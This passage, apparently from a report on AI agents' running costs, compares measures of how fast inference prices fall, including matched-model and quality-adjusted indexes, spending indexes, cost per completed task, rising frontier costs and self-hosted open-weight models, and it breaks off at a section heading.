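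How fast an agent's inference bill falls depends on how demanding its work is. The bill may collapse within a year if only the newest models can do the work, but it will probably fall much more slowly, perhaps around 5-fold a year, if a model from two years ago already did it well.

### Price indexes for the models on sale

Statistical agencies usually measure inflation by comparing the price of the same product at different times. A matched-model index does this for AI by averaging the price changes of existing models. Suppose model A costs $2 per million tokens in January and February, and in February a much better model B goes on sale, also for $2. Buyers now get more for their money, but the index doesn't move, because A's price hasn't changed and B has no January price for comparison.

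A quality-adjusted index tries to count the improvement. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built both kinds from 21,024 posted prices, most of them recovered from archived web pages. To measure quality, Zhu combined 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks into a single capability number for each of 782 models, much as an exam board puts results from different papers on one scale. The quality-adjusted index comes from a regression,

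```
log(price) = a + b·capability + d(month)
```

in which b is the extra log price that goes with an extra unit of capability, and d(month) is a separate term for each month. The change in d from one month to the next is the change in price at constant capability. It equals the change in the average log price minus b times the change in average capability.

In the example above, let B be one standard deviation more capable than A, and let b be 0.56, the median in Zhu's main estimate. When B joins A, average capability rises by half a standard deviation and the average price stays the same. The index therefore falls by 0.28 in logs, or 24%, while the matched-model index doesn't change.

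Zhu found a similar gap in the real market. From January 2025 to July 2026, the matched-model index fell 7% a year, while the quality-adjusted index fell about 40% a year (a log rate of 0.51), with a 95% interval of 10% to 59% (log rates of 0.11 to 0.89). The average posted price of the models on sale rose slightly. The whole decline came from new models that offered more capability for about the same money.

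The fall also came in steps. Half of it happened in February and September 2025, when DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and the smaller versions of GPT-5 entered the data. From January to July 2026 the quality-adjusted index didn't fall. Its monthly changes add up to +0.05, with an interval from −0.19 to +0.28.

That flat half-year misses most of the year's price cuts. Zhu's main estimate stops just before the Luna cut on 30 July, and most of the other cuts came after it. Including August raises the log rate to 0.73, which the paper's first version reported as its main result. Zhu later dropped August because its prices came from a different source and the models with a price in both months showed a median change of zero. The index's drop in August therefore mostly reflected the change of source.

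The benchmarks are a larger source of uncertainty. If a model has seen a benchmark's questions during training, its score overstates its ability. Ten benchmarks link older and newer models on Zhu's scale, and six of them show a pattern consistent with this kind of contamination. With all ten, the log rate is between 0.51 and 0.89, depending on how Zhu treats measurement error. Leaving out the six lowers it to between 0.34 and 0.38 but barely changes the ranking of models. The rate can change this much because a price index depends on the distances between models as well as their order.

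The same problem affects the studies of fixed scores, where it probably exaggerates the fall in price. A cheap new model that has memorised part of a test will appear to match an older model's ability for almost nothing. Nobody has shown how much of the 13-fold figure comes from this.

A simpler approach is to ignore capability and follow posted prices within each part of the market. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, did this with 62 prices from 2020 to 2026. Input prices halved about every 1.1 years for models under $0.50 per million tokens and every 1.55 years for models between $0.50 and $5, but showed no clear trend for models above $5. The fits explain only 19% of the variation in the cheapest group and 31% in the middle one. Du also sorted models partly by price, so a model whose price fell far enough would leave its group. Still, the result for the expensive group matches the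 pattern in Zhu's data, where companies mostly offered better models at the old price.

### What customers pay for an average token

Posted prices don't show which models people use. Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* tries to capture this with a daily average price per million tokens, weighted by usage, across more than 300 models. The index started in December 2025 and had nearly doubled at its peak, according to 李's Wallstreetcn article *AI Token支出指数跌近20%，用户边际付费意愿或现降温迹象*. Phillips (2026) reported in the Axios article *The AI boom has a new complication* that the index peaked at $2.07 in late May 2026 and was 54% lower by late October. On 21 November it stood at $0.65, down from $0.79 a week earlier and 69% below the peak.

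Ramp, a company that manages corporate spending, publishes a similar index of what American businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic. Phillips reports that the index peaked at $1.22 in late February and had fallen 48% by October. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reported a peak of $1.15 in March and a price of 68 cents in early September, a fall of 41%. The peaks may differ because Ramp revised its figures or averaged them over different periods.

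Neither index keeps the mix of models constant. Suppose one model costs $4 per million tokens and another costs $0.50, and customers split their use evenly between them. The average price is $2.25. If customers move half of their use of the expensive model to the cheap one, the average drops to about $1.38, a fall of 39%, although neither model's price has changed. Something like this happened in 2026, when the leading models' share of usage in Ramp's data fell from about 53% in early August to 45% in September. Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian told Roytburg that companies were steering employees towards cheaper models.

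A change in the mix of models customers use can also push the average price up. Silicon Data's index nearly doubled between December and May, while Zhu's matched-model index was almost flat from January to July. The two indexes cover different sets of models, so the comparison is rough, but most of the rise in Silicon Data's index probably came from customers moving to expensive models. An agent that stayed on the same model would probably have seen little change in its break-even revenue, but anyone who used the index to measure the agent's running costs would have concluded that this revenue was doubling.

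Longer agent sessions also distort the average. Chris Clark of OpenRouter told Phillips that agents bring down the average price because so many of their tokens are cheap cache reads. This can happen even as an agent's bill rises. At Luna's launch prices, the example agent's billion tokens cost $205 a month before failures, or about 21 cents per million. If each call re-reads twice as much text, the agent uses 1.95 billion tokens and pays $300, so its bill rises by almost half while its average price falls by a quarter, to about 15 cents per million.

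### Why the estimates disagree

The table shows what each measure holds constant. The last column applies each yearly rate to the example agent on Astra, with its other costs fixed at $55. It leaves out the spending indexes because a change in the average customer's choice of model doesn't affect this agent's bill.

| What it tracks | What stays constant | Period | Fall | Agent's upkeep a year later |
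|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest model, per token | Benchmark score | Late 2021 to early 2025 | 9 to 900-fold a year | $212 to $57 |
| Cheapest models, per benchmark run | Benchmark score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10-fold a year | $338 to $197 |
| Cheapest route, per question | Benchmark score | 2023 to 2026 | 13-fold a year | $164 |
| Matched-model index | The model | January 2025 to July 2026 | 7% a year | $1,372 |
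| Quality-adjusted index | Estimated capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | About 40% a year | $905 |
| Silicon Data's spending index | Nothing | Late May to 21 November 2026 | 69% in total | Not applicable |
| Ramp's spending index | Nothing | Late February to late October 2026 | 48% in total | Not applicable |

Most of the gap between 7% and 13-fold comes from different assumptions about whether customers switch models. The matched-model figure applies to customers who never switch, and the fixed-score figures apply to those who move to the cheapest adequate model as soon as it appears. Zhu's quality-adjusted index weights every listing equally, including many that neither kind of customer would choose.

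That doesn't explain the whole difference. Zhu also tracked the price per token of the cheapest model above a given capability, which is close to the fixed-score method. That price fell by 37% a year for capability above the January 2025 median, and by 57% a year for capability above the 75th percentile. Both declines are far slower than 13-fold. Part of the difference may come from measuring price per token, which doesn't include the savings when a newer model answers a question with fewer tokens or at a lower reasoning setting. The benchmarks and months also differ.

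The measured rate also depends on which models are included. For 56 models with usage records from 2025, a version of Zhu's index fell about 7-fold a year, or about 22-fold when Zhu weighted it by usage. The weighted estimate is within the range of the fixed-score studies, but the sample is small and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 5-fold to 58-fold. Heavily used models may get cheaper faster than rarely used ones.

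### The right rate for a given agent

An agent can keep running as long as some affordable model does its work well enough. If the agent or its owner can change models, its inference cost is best measured by the price of a fixed level of capability. Switching often takes little more than changing the model name in the scaffolding's settings and doing some testing. Costs fall in jumps, when a suitable new model comes out or a company cuts a price, so a smooth yearly rate can be badly wrong over a few months.

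The published rates come from exam questions and puzzles, which don't involve the long histories, tool calls and repeated attempts that make up much of an agent's bill. Zhu's data could not establish any fall in the quality-adjusted price of a completed task. Repricing the agent's own work on the cheapest model that can do it is better than applying any of these averages.

Some agents can't switch models, perhaps because the owner has stopped maintaining them or because their instructions work properly with only one model. Such an agent pays that model's posted price, and the matched-model index is the nearest published guide to how that price changes. Gundlach and colleagues found only one case, in the period they studied, of a company changing the token price of a closed model already on sale. The 2026 price cuts to Luna and Sol were exceptions.

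An old open-weight model can become more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues saw prices rise for some models, usually because the cheapest hosting companies had stopped offering them, and excluded those rises because they didn't reflect a change in technology. Excluding them makes sense for measuring progress, but an agent tied to one of those models would still have had to pay more, and its break-even revenue would have gone up while every fixed-score study showed costs falling.

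Agents that can switch models probably matter most to someone drafting a threshold, since an agent that manages its own money has an obvious reason to look for a cheaper model. A rule that assumed every agent stays on its original model would set break-even revenue too high for agents that can switch, and would miss some that already cover their costs.

### What made the price fall

A lower price can come from needing less computation, from cheaper computation or from a smaller profit margin. Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate these causes by comparing open-weight models with other models. Any company can host an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. A fall in that price should mostly reflect technology.

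Among open-weight models, the cost of reaching a given score on GPQA Diamond fell 4.6-fold a year. Part of that fall came from cheaper hardware. Gundlach and colleagues used earlier research to put the yearly fall in the cost of a given amount of hardware performance at 30%, a factor of 1.43. Dividing 4.6 by 1.43 leaves a 3.2-fold yearly fall, and the same calculation for the maths benchmark gives 3.3. Gundlach and colleagues attribute this roughly threefold gain to better algorithms.

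"Algorithms" here covers nearly everything except chips, including better training data and distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output. One well-documented technique is the mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of a model's parameters for each token. Du's example is a DeepSeek model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion, cutting the computation per token about 18-fold.

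Comparing open-weight models with the whole market gives a rough idea of how much competition lowered prices. On GPQA Diamond, prices fell 5.3-fold for all models and 4.6-fold for open-weight ones, which leaves a factor of only 1.15 that competition could explain. On the maths benchmark, they fell 11.7-fold and 4.7-fold, which leaves a factor of 2.5. These results differ so much that competition could have been either a minor cause or almost as important as algorithms.

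The threefold figure is also uncertain, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8 on GPQA Diamond. The gain disappears if the calculation includes open-weight models that were worse value than earlier ones. Another LessWrong post, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, argues for a far higher rate when the goal is to match an ability that earlier models already had, though its author agrees that later models' familiarity with benchmarks inflates such estimates. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that published estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of about ten.

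Du also attributes the price fall to software and finds that hardware contributed almost nothing. That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because Du assigns to technology any part of the fall that the measured inputs don't explain, which would include a cut in profit margins.

Newer evidence suggests that hardware matters more for agents than a general measure of chip performance implies. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing capacity could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. These figures measure quantity, so they don't show how much of the gain reached customers as lower prices.

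Competition was easier to see in 2026. *Token支出指数，自峰值已腰斩* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news service 财联社, quotes the investment officer Charles-Henry Monchau, who attributed part of the summer's fall in Silicon Data's index to Chinese open models such as Kimi K3. Kharazian told Phillips that billions of dollars of business spending can switch providers when a new model comes out. A provider that can lose customers that quickly has a strong reason to match a rival's price, even if its own costs haven't changed.

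An earlier case shows how much of a price can be margin. When DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 at $0.55 per million input tokens, OpenAI was charging $15 for its rival model, o1. Du takes this as evidence that the high price of reasoning reflected market power, since DeepSeek could hardly have sold R1 so cheaply if reasoning were inherently expensive. This assumes that DeepSeek covered its costs.

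It is much harder to establish whether companies sell tokens below cost. Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, objected that investors have let AI companies run large losses, so part of the fall in prices may be a subsidy. But a company can make money on every token and still lose money overall, because it also pays for research and for training new models. Gundlach and colleagues' method can't settle the question, because a growing subsidy would look like competition for closed models and like better algorithms for open-weight models.

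The clearest signs of subsidy come from plans that don't charge by the token. On 1 June 2026, GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, switched from charging per request to charging per token, and some users' monthly bills rose more than tenfold, according to 叶's *Token烧不动了？* on Wallstreetcn.

### Which causes could reverse

Gains from better algorithms are the least likely to reverse. People who have downloaded an efficient open-weight model can keep running it, whatever other companies charge. If progress slowed, break-even revenue would fall more slowly, but it wouldn't return to its old level.

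Developers can raise prices to restore their margins at any time. DeepSeek raised the price of V4 Flash within months of its launch, as the previous section described, and Monchau noted that several developers had started to charge prices that vary with demand. OpenAI's July price cut for Luna suggests how large a reversal could be. The two efficiency gains that OpenAI cited would together justify a price about 30% lower. If the rest of the cut came out of OpenAI's margin and the company reversed that part, the example agent's upkeep would rise from $104 to about $226, still well below the $301 it needed before the cut. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because OpenAI also credited earlier improvements.

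Competition limits how far such a price increase can go. An agent that can switch models would pay only the difference in price between its present model and the next cheapest one that can do the job as an extra cost. Prices would rise generally only if most of the market raised them together, which could happen if chips became more expensive.

Hardware shortages may be pushing up the cost of running AI models. 李 reported in mid-2026 that high-end chips and the high-bandwidth memory they depend on were in short supply, and that the shortage might last until 2028. The report gives no memory prices, so we can't tell from it how much costs rose. Silicon Data's rental indexes for 21 November put Nvidia's H100 chip at $3.10 an hour and the newer B200 at $6.94. Each had moved by 7.6% within a week, and one day's rates don't show a trend over the year. At those rates, a B200 has to produce more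 than 2.2 times as many tokens per hour as an H100 to lower the rental cost of each token, so a newer chip isn't automatically a cheaper way to run a model.

Token prices fell through the second half of 2026 despite the shortage, which suggests that better software and thinner margins outweighed any increase in hardware costs. If chip rents doubled and hosting companies passed on the whole increase, inference bills would at most double. The example agent on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash would then need about $98 a month instead of $77. If costs fell 13-fold a year, the decline would cancel out that doubling in a little over three months. At Zhu's rate of 40% a year, it would take 16 months.

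## Why cheaper tokens do not always make finished work cheaper

Customers pay an agent for finished work, so what matters to its finances is the cost of each job that a customer accepts. Token prices are only one part of that cost. The agent may also use more tokens on each attempt, or fail more often, and either can cancel out a price cut:

```
cost per completed task = price per token × tokens per attempt / success rate
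```

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) uses the same measure. Dividing the cost per attempt by the success rate, R, accounts for repeated attempts, provided the attempts are independent. A model that never succeeds has an infinite cost per completed task, however cheap its tokens are.

The same figure is the lowest fee that covers the agent's inference. This holds even if customers never allow a second attempt, because the fees from the share R of jobs that succeed have to cover the cost of all the attempts.

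Erol and colleagues also calculated the cost of solving a problem with either a given model or a human expert, whichever was cheaper. For competition maths problems, the cost was $14.67 with GPT-4o mini and $2.85 with o1, a reasoning model whose tokens cost far more. GPT-4o mini failed so often that a person had to do most of the work.

### A cheaper model that costs more per job

Suppose an agent can choose between two models, and model B costs half as much per token as model A. The prices below are averages over all the kinds of token the agent uses.

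| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $2.00 | $1.00 |
| Tokens per attempt | 500,000 | 900,000 |
| Cost per attempt | $1.00 | $0.90 |
| Success rate | 80% | 60% |
| **Cost per completed task** | **$1.25** | **$1.50** |

Model B costs 20% more than model A per accepted job. Its price would have to fall to about 83 cents per million tokens to match model A's cost per job. Checking the work widens the gap, because the agent also has to check failed attempts and model B has more of them. At 20 cents a check, the cost per accepted job rises to $1.50 for model A and $1.83 for model B.

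Dividing by the success rate can also understate the cost, because attempts at the same job often aren't independent. If model B always succeeds on 60% of jobs and never on the other 40%, an agent that tries each job up to three times will make 18 attempts at ten jobs and finish six, at a cost of $2.70 per finished job. An assessor with access to the agent's records should therefore divide the agent's total spending by the number of jobs customers accepted, instead of relying on an estimated success rate.

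### Why token use differs so much

*The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (2026) compares eight leading reasoning models on 12 kinds of task. In 32% of the comparisons between two models, the one with the lower listed price had the higher total cost, in the worst case 28 times higher. The main cause is that models write out different amounts of reasoning before answering. On the same question, one model may use ten times as many reasoning tokens as another.

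Customers rarely see this reasoning, but they pay for it. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that reasoning typically accounted for about 95% of spending on generated tokens when it was switched on. A model's token price is a poor guide to how many tokens it will use. In the pilot for *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), an experiment in which models took a graduate economics exam, the expensive Claude Opus models used about 700 tokens per answer, while Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent, which had a low token price, used more than 10,000.

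Even the number of input tokens can differ for the same text, because each developer divides text into tokens differently. *Switchcraft* (2026) measured the cost of using Qwen-3.5-9B and GPT-5-nano to choose and call software tools. Qwen had the lower listed price but cost 29% more per query, partly because it split the same text into about twice as many tokens.

The example agent's monthly budget was lower on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash than on Luna, but this assumes equal token use. If the agent needed more than about 2.3 times as many tokens on DeepSeek, Luna would be cheaper. A gap that large is realistic. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* found that open-weight models used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones, although the models it tested are now old.

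An agent's costs can also change a lot without a change of model. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, varied the "reasoning effort" setting that many models offer and kept the tasks, prompts and scaffolding the same. On software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every setting, raising the effort increased the average cost from $0.27 to $1.24. Each model call involved more computation, and the number of calls rose from about 15 to 28, so the model reprocessed a growing history more often.

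Switching reasoning off could also raise costs. On tasks GPT-5.6 Luna could solve both without reasoning and at low effort, it cost 4.6 times as much without reasoning and made 21.5 calls per task instead of 5.4.

Sun and colleagues started at the lowest effort and raised it only after an attempt failed a check. This solved at least as many tasks as always using the highest effort, and cost less for most of the closed models. But it requires a reliable check. A coding agent can often run tests, while an agent that writes advertising copy may not find out it has failed until the customer complains.

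### Rising costs for the newest models

The most capable models have become more expensive to run even as token prices have fallen. Gundlach and colleagues found that each year, running whichever model held the record on a benchmark became 3 to 18 times more expensive, while reaching a fixed score became 5 to 10 times cheaper. They explain the difference with an example in which inference gets ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much of it, so the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

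The trend is uncertain because it is based on only seven record-setting models on the science exam GPQA Diamond and five on each of the maths and software benchmarks.

The link between spending and progress also varied by subject. Roughly half of the improvement on GPQA Diamond was associated with higher spending. On the software and maths benchmarks, record scores improved only 12% and 14% faster than scores at a fixed cost. This suggests that an agent with a fixed budget would have nearly kept up with the best models in software but fallen well behind in science.

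The leading models have become cheaper per token since the end of the period these data cover. A job would cost more on GPT-6.2 Astra than it did on GPT-6 Astra only if it took at least 1.65 times as many tokens.

### Ord and Denain on the cost of an agent's hour

A rising cost per job does not necessarily make agents less competitive, because newer models also do longer jobs. If an agent's cost per job triples but each job would also take a person three times as long, the agent costs the same relative to human labour. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), therefore asked what agents cost per hour of human work replaced.

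Ord calculated an hourly cost for each model by dividing the cost of a task as long as the model's METR "time horizon" by that length in hours. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. His figures come from a METR chart that shows how each model's time horizon grows with spending.

At the most economical point on each curve, the cost ranged from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for OpenAI's o3. A human software engineer cost about $120 an hour. Near the limit of what each model could do, costs were much higher, at $13 an hour for Grok 4 and $350 for o3.

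Models with longer time horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord considered this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and expected practical use of agents to fall further behind what the best ones could do. He cautioned that his sample was small, that he hadn't fitted a trend over time, and that METR had estimated the costs of some OpenAI models from the costs of an older, probably more expensive model.

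His dollar figures are probably too high for another reason. METR's chart shows the maximum spending allowed on any one task, and raising that maximum lengthens the time horizon partly by letting the model finish much longer tasks. GPT-5 needed a limit of more than $10 per task to reach a time horizon of one to two hours, but its median successful run on tasks of that length cost $1.29. In METR's data, successful runs near each leading model's time horizon cost roughly 3% of what a person would, and that share hasn't risen as models improved. The 3% figure could be too low, because models may succeed mostly on tasks that happen to be cheap, but the evidence that hourly costs are rising still looks weak.

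Jean-Stanislas Denain raised a different objection in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply mainly to another of Ord's essays. Ord's analysis included only models that were among the best available when they came out, so it couldn't show how much cheaper the same work became later.

Denain's main example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. Scoring about 27% took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. GPT-5.2 cost roughly three times as much per token, but its total cost was still about a third of o4-mini's. Denain estimates that such costs generally fall very roughly 5 to 10-fold a year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 would cost $500 two years later.

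Ord and Denain disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Denain accepts that difficult new tasks often need many steps, and that someone has to pay for them each time. Ord expects new abilities to become affordable after a wait. They differ mainly over how much that wait matters. Denain also warns that the fall in cost may be partly an illusion, because small models trained on the output of larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than their general ability justifies. An agent relying on such a model could fail at real jobs more often than the model's scores imply.

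### Falling costs for a fixed standard

Other data on whole tasks support the direction Denain describes. WeirdML is a benchmark of 19 unusual machine-learning problems in which a model writes code and revises it over several rounds. The cost of reaching a given score on it halved about every two months between 2023 and mid-2025. GPT-4 cost about 60 cents per task, and a small open-weight model later reached the same score for 0.14 cents.

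CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* (2026), by Benjamin Dichter, gives a more recent estimate. Dichter used an index that combines nine tests, with multi-step agent tasks making up about a third of the score. The cost of reaching one level of performance fell from $1.22 per task in February 2026 to $0.022 in August, a 56-fold drop in under six months. OpenAI cut Luna's prices by 80% during that period, which could account for a factor of five. The drop is also unusually steep, since Dichter expects a 100-fold drop to take about a year.

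Dichter's company wanted to check about 10,000 scientific papers for signs that their authors had reused shared data. In March this would have cost several thousand dollars. By August it cost a little over $100 with a model of the same ability.

Zhu's index showed the quality-adjusted price of a token falling 40% a year, but Zhu could not establish that the price of a completed task fell too. To estimate the price per task, Zhu multiplied each model's posted price by the number of output tokens it used on a fixed set of tests, then adjusted for capability. Three versions of the calculation, covering different months, gave yearly changes of +36%, +120% and −38%, all too uncertain to rule out either a rise or a fall. The −38% estimate came from Zhu's main method and had a 95% interval from a 77% fall to an 86% rise.

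The main problem was that the testing company Artificial Analysis measured token counts only once, in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to assume that each model had used the same number in every earlier month. Two-thirds of the observations depend on that assumption. The data also include only 14 of the 87 models that Epoch AI identified as the cheapest way to reach some level of performance, so they can't be used to test Epoch AI's finding of a 13-fold yearly fall. Zhu has withdrawn the result for completed tasks that the paper's first version reported.

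Zhu's result is therefore a reason to doubt precise estimates of how fast costs are falling, but it does not show that finished work has stopped getting cheaper. The studies that measure the cost of meeting a fixed standard all find large falls. However, they use benchmarks, where the questions stay the same and scoring an answer costs almost nothing.

### How both trends can be true

A given job can get cheaper every year while the hardest job that agents can do gets more expensive. Suppose that each year the best model can do a harder job, which costs three times as much as the previous year's hardest job did when it was new. Suppose also that the cost of each job then falls fivefold a year. Both rates are at the low end of the ranges that Gundlach and colleagues found.

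| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job first possible in year 0 | $10 | $2 | $0.40 |
| Job first possible in year 1 | – | $30 | $6 |
| Job first possible in year 2 | – | – | $90 |

An agent's cost per job falls from $10 to 40 cents if its customers are happy with the first job, but rises to $90 if they always want the newest kind of work. Customers who want whatever was new a year ago are much cheaper to serve, but their cost still triples, from $2 in year 1 to $6 in year 2.

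The result depends on how quickly customers raise their standards. Let g be the yearly increase in the cost of the newest work, and d the yearly fall in the cost of a fixed job. If customers' standards rise each year by a fraction v of that year's progress in the best models, the agent's cost per job changes each year by a factor of

```
g^v / d^(1 − v)
```

With g = 3 and d = 5, the agent's costs fall as long as v is below about 0.6. They drop by 23% a year at v = 0.5 and rise by 52% a year at v = 0.75. If the cost of the newest work rose 18-fold a year instead of threefold (g = 18), the agent's costs would rise once v passed about 0.36.

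This assumes steady rates, and v is hard to measure. An assessor could estimate it roughly by checking the agent's records for how old each model was when customers accepted its work. If the agent has had to replace its model every few months to keep its customers, v is probably close to 1.

### What rising standards cost an agent

The example agent finishes about four long jobs a day, or 120 a month. Its upkeep costs 87 cents per job on Luna and $12.26 on GPT-6.2 Astra. If its customers insisted on work that only Astra could do, the agent would need about 14 times as much income from each job to break even.

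Luna's tokens are so much cheaper than Astra's that even if nine out of ten attempts on Luna were rejected, upkeep would be $3.88 per finished job, less than a third of the cost on Astra. But customers are unlikely to tolerate nine bad attempts, so the agent would have to find the good one itself, and Luna would have to be capable of the job.

Some buyers want better work than any current model can deliver. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, on some of its own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Cheaper tokens make no difference to such a buyer until a better model comes out.

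On very hard work, a model may succeed so rarely that most of the money goes on failed attempts. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) tested agents on 56 physics research tasks, and the best, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 27.4% of the time. At that rate, an agent would need an average of 3.6 attempts per success, and someone would have to be able to tell which results were right. Pass rates generally rose with spending, but Opus 5.5 did better than two more expensive Claude models.

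Buyers may also prefer the best model when a cheaper one would be good enough. Dichter, who wrote about how far costs had fallen, has chosen models for coding agents almost entirely for their capability, believing that better work is worth the money. An agent selling code to customers who share that belief would have to keep buying expensive models, or compete on price for less demanding work.

An assessor should therefore calculate break-even revenue for the model that the agent's customers will accept, which may not be the one it uses now. An agent earning $200 a month on Luna covers its $104 upkeep. If customers started rejecting that work and the agent had to move to Astra, it would need $1,471 a month, even though no token price had risen.

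## Small open-weight models and the cost of running one's own

Every price so far has come from a company that sells tokens. An agent whose customers accept the work of a smaller model has another option. The agent or its owner can download an open-weight model and run it on a graphics card, a chip made mainly for computer games that also runs language models well. The inference term in the break-even condition then depends on the cost of the card. For a rented card it is

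```
C_inf = hourly rate × hours rented
```

and for a card that the agent or its owner buys,

```
C_inf = (purchase price − resale value) / months of use + electricity
```

Neither formula contains a price per token, so the model's developer can't raise the agent's costs. One model an agent could run this way is Muse Glimmer, which Meta released in August 2026 for running agents on home computers. According to Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the model has 29.6 billion parameters, and the smaller of two compressed versions fits on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. Its Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use without payment to Meta.

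People can also buy access to an open-weight model by the token, at a price the developer doesn't control either. Meta wasn't selling access to Glimmer at its release (Artificial Analysis, 2026), so hosting companies set the price. CloudPrice lists DeepInfra at $0.30 per million input tokens, $1.20 for output and $0.04 for cache reads, and Fireworks at $0.35, $1.50 and $0.04. Qubrid AI charges $0.25, $1.05 and $0.03, while Doubleword charges $0.11, $0.32 and $0.01. The billion-token budget used earlier would cost $67 at Fireworks and $17 at Doubleword. But Doubleword mainly handles requests that can wait, and its immediate service has limited availability, so an always-on agent might not be able to count on the lowest price.

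### How developers get more out of a small model

In distillation, a small model learns from a larger one. Ordinary training uses only the token that came next in a text. A larger model can also supply the probability it assigned to every other possible token, so the small model learns which alternatives were nearly right. Meta says, in an account carried by IT-Online, that it trained Glimmer this way on the outputs of Muse Spark, a more capable model that it doesn't offer for download.

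Developers also train small models for much longer than they used to. The influential 2022 Chinchilla analysis estimated how much text a model of a given size should be trained on to make the best use of a training budget, but it did not include the cost of running the model afterwards. A developer who expects heavy use can train a smaller model on far more text, which raises the one-time cost of training but saves money on every token the model later processes. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the ratio of training data to active parameters has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, and that by mid-2025 it was 20 times the Chinchilla ratio in recent models. Smaller models tend to be trained on more text per parameter. In Epoch AI's data, Qwen2-72B had 96 tokens of training text per parameter, while Nemotron-4 340B, released a week later, had 26.

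The mixture-of-experts design saves computation by using only some of a model's parameters for each token. It doesn't save memory in the same way, because all the parameters have to stay in memory in case the next token needs them. Willison (2026) gives the size of an updated DeepSeek V4 Flash as 167 GB, about seven times what a 24 GB card can hold. The design therefore helps hosting companies more than someone with a single graphics card. Glimmer is a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token (Raschka, *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes*).

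Lower numerical precision saves memory. At 16 bits per parameter, Glimmer would take up about 59 GB. Rounding the parameters to roughly 4 bits shrinks the file to 16.8 GB. Meta measured an average loss of 1.0% across 15 benchmarks from this rounding, and 0.2% for a 19.7 GB version meant for 32 GB cards.

The card's remaining memory has to hold the stored results for the agent's history. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a 24 GB card could run a model of up to about 27 billion parameters with 8,000 tokens of history, but an agent's history can be more than ten times that long. Glimmer can fit longer histories because three-quarters of its layers use only the last 2,048 tokens. Even four histories of 131,000 tokens take up a few gigabytes.

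### How far small and open models trail the best

Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* describes a measure called capability density. The team fits a curve relating size to performance for a set of reference models. If a 10-billion-parameter model performs as well as a 40-billion-parameter reference model would, its density is 4. Among 51 open-weight models, the highest density doubled about every 3.5 months from February 2023 to April 2025, a rate of nearly 11-fold growth a year.

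*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) found a similar rate with a simpler method. Puri averaged each model's scores on six tests, using more than 5,000 models from a public leaderboard. The model size needed to average 35% fell about tenfold in a year. The leaderboard closed in February 2025, so that year probably ended around then. Both rates are at the top of the range that Gundlach and colleagues found for the falling price of a fixed score. Puri warns that here too, good test scores may exaggerate how useful the models are.

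More recent evidence on model size is poor. An index by AIMultiple, covering 99 models up to October 2026, grew 4.6-fold in 2025 and doubled in 2026. The index switched to harder tests in 2025, which makes that year's growth, and therefore the apparent slowdown, hard to interpret.

From January to late May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI, compared with three months in an earlier analysis. The four-month figure is generous to open models because it counts one as having caught up unless the closed model is clearly better. If the open model must score higher outright, the lag is six months. The average gap on Epoch AI's combined capability index was 8 points. Epoch AI found that the best models have gained about 14 points a year on that index since late 2024, so 8 points is about seven months of progress. Lags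 were also six to seven months in later tests of furniture assembly and cyber skills.

Even these figures may overstate how good open-weight models are, since they tend to do worse on tests whose questions aren't public. An open model can also be only a few months behind and still be much less capable. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compared scores in June and found that the best open model matched a closed model from only 3.4 months earlier. But it scored 51 on the index used, while the best closed model scored 60.

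Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the leading open models are now good enough to matter commercially. In their view, nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025, but GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

Many of the leading open models are far too large for a home computer. Epoch AI's figures from August 2025 show that models people could run on an RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card, trailed the best models by six to eight months on three test-based measures and by twelve months in a ranking based on users' preferences. A rough update gives a similar gap of nine months. Meta lists a score of 85.7% on the science exam GPQA Diamond for Gemma 4 31B, which Google released in April 2026. In Epoch AI's data, a leading model first passed that score in July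 2025.

### One month's work on an API, a rented card and an owned one

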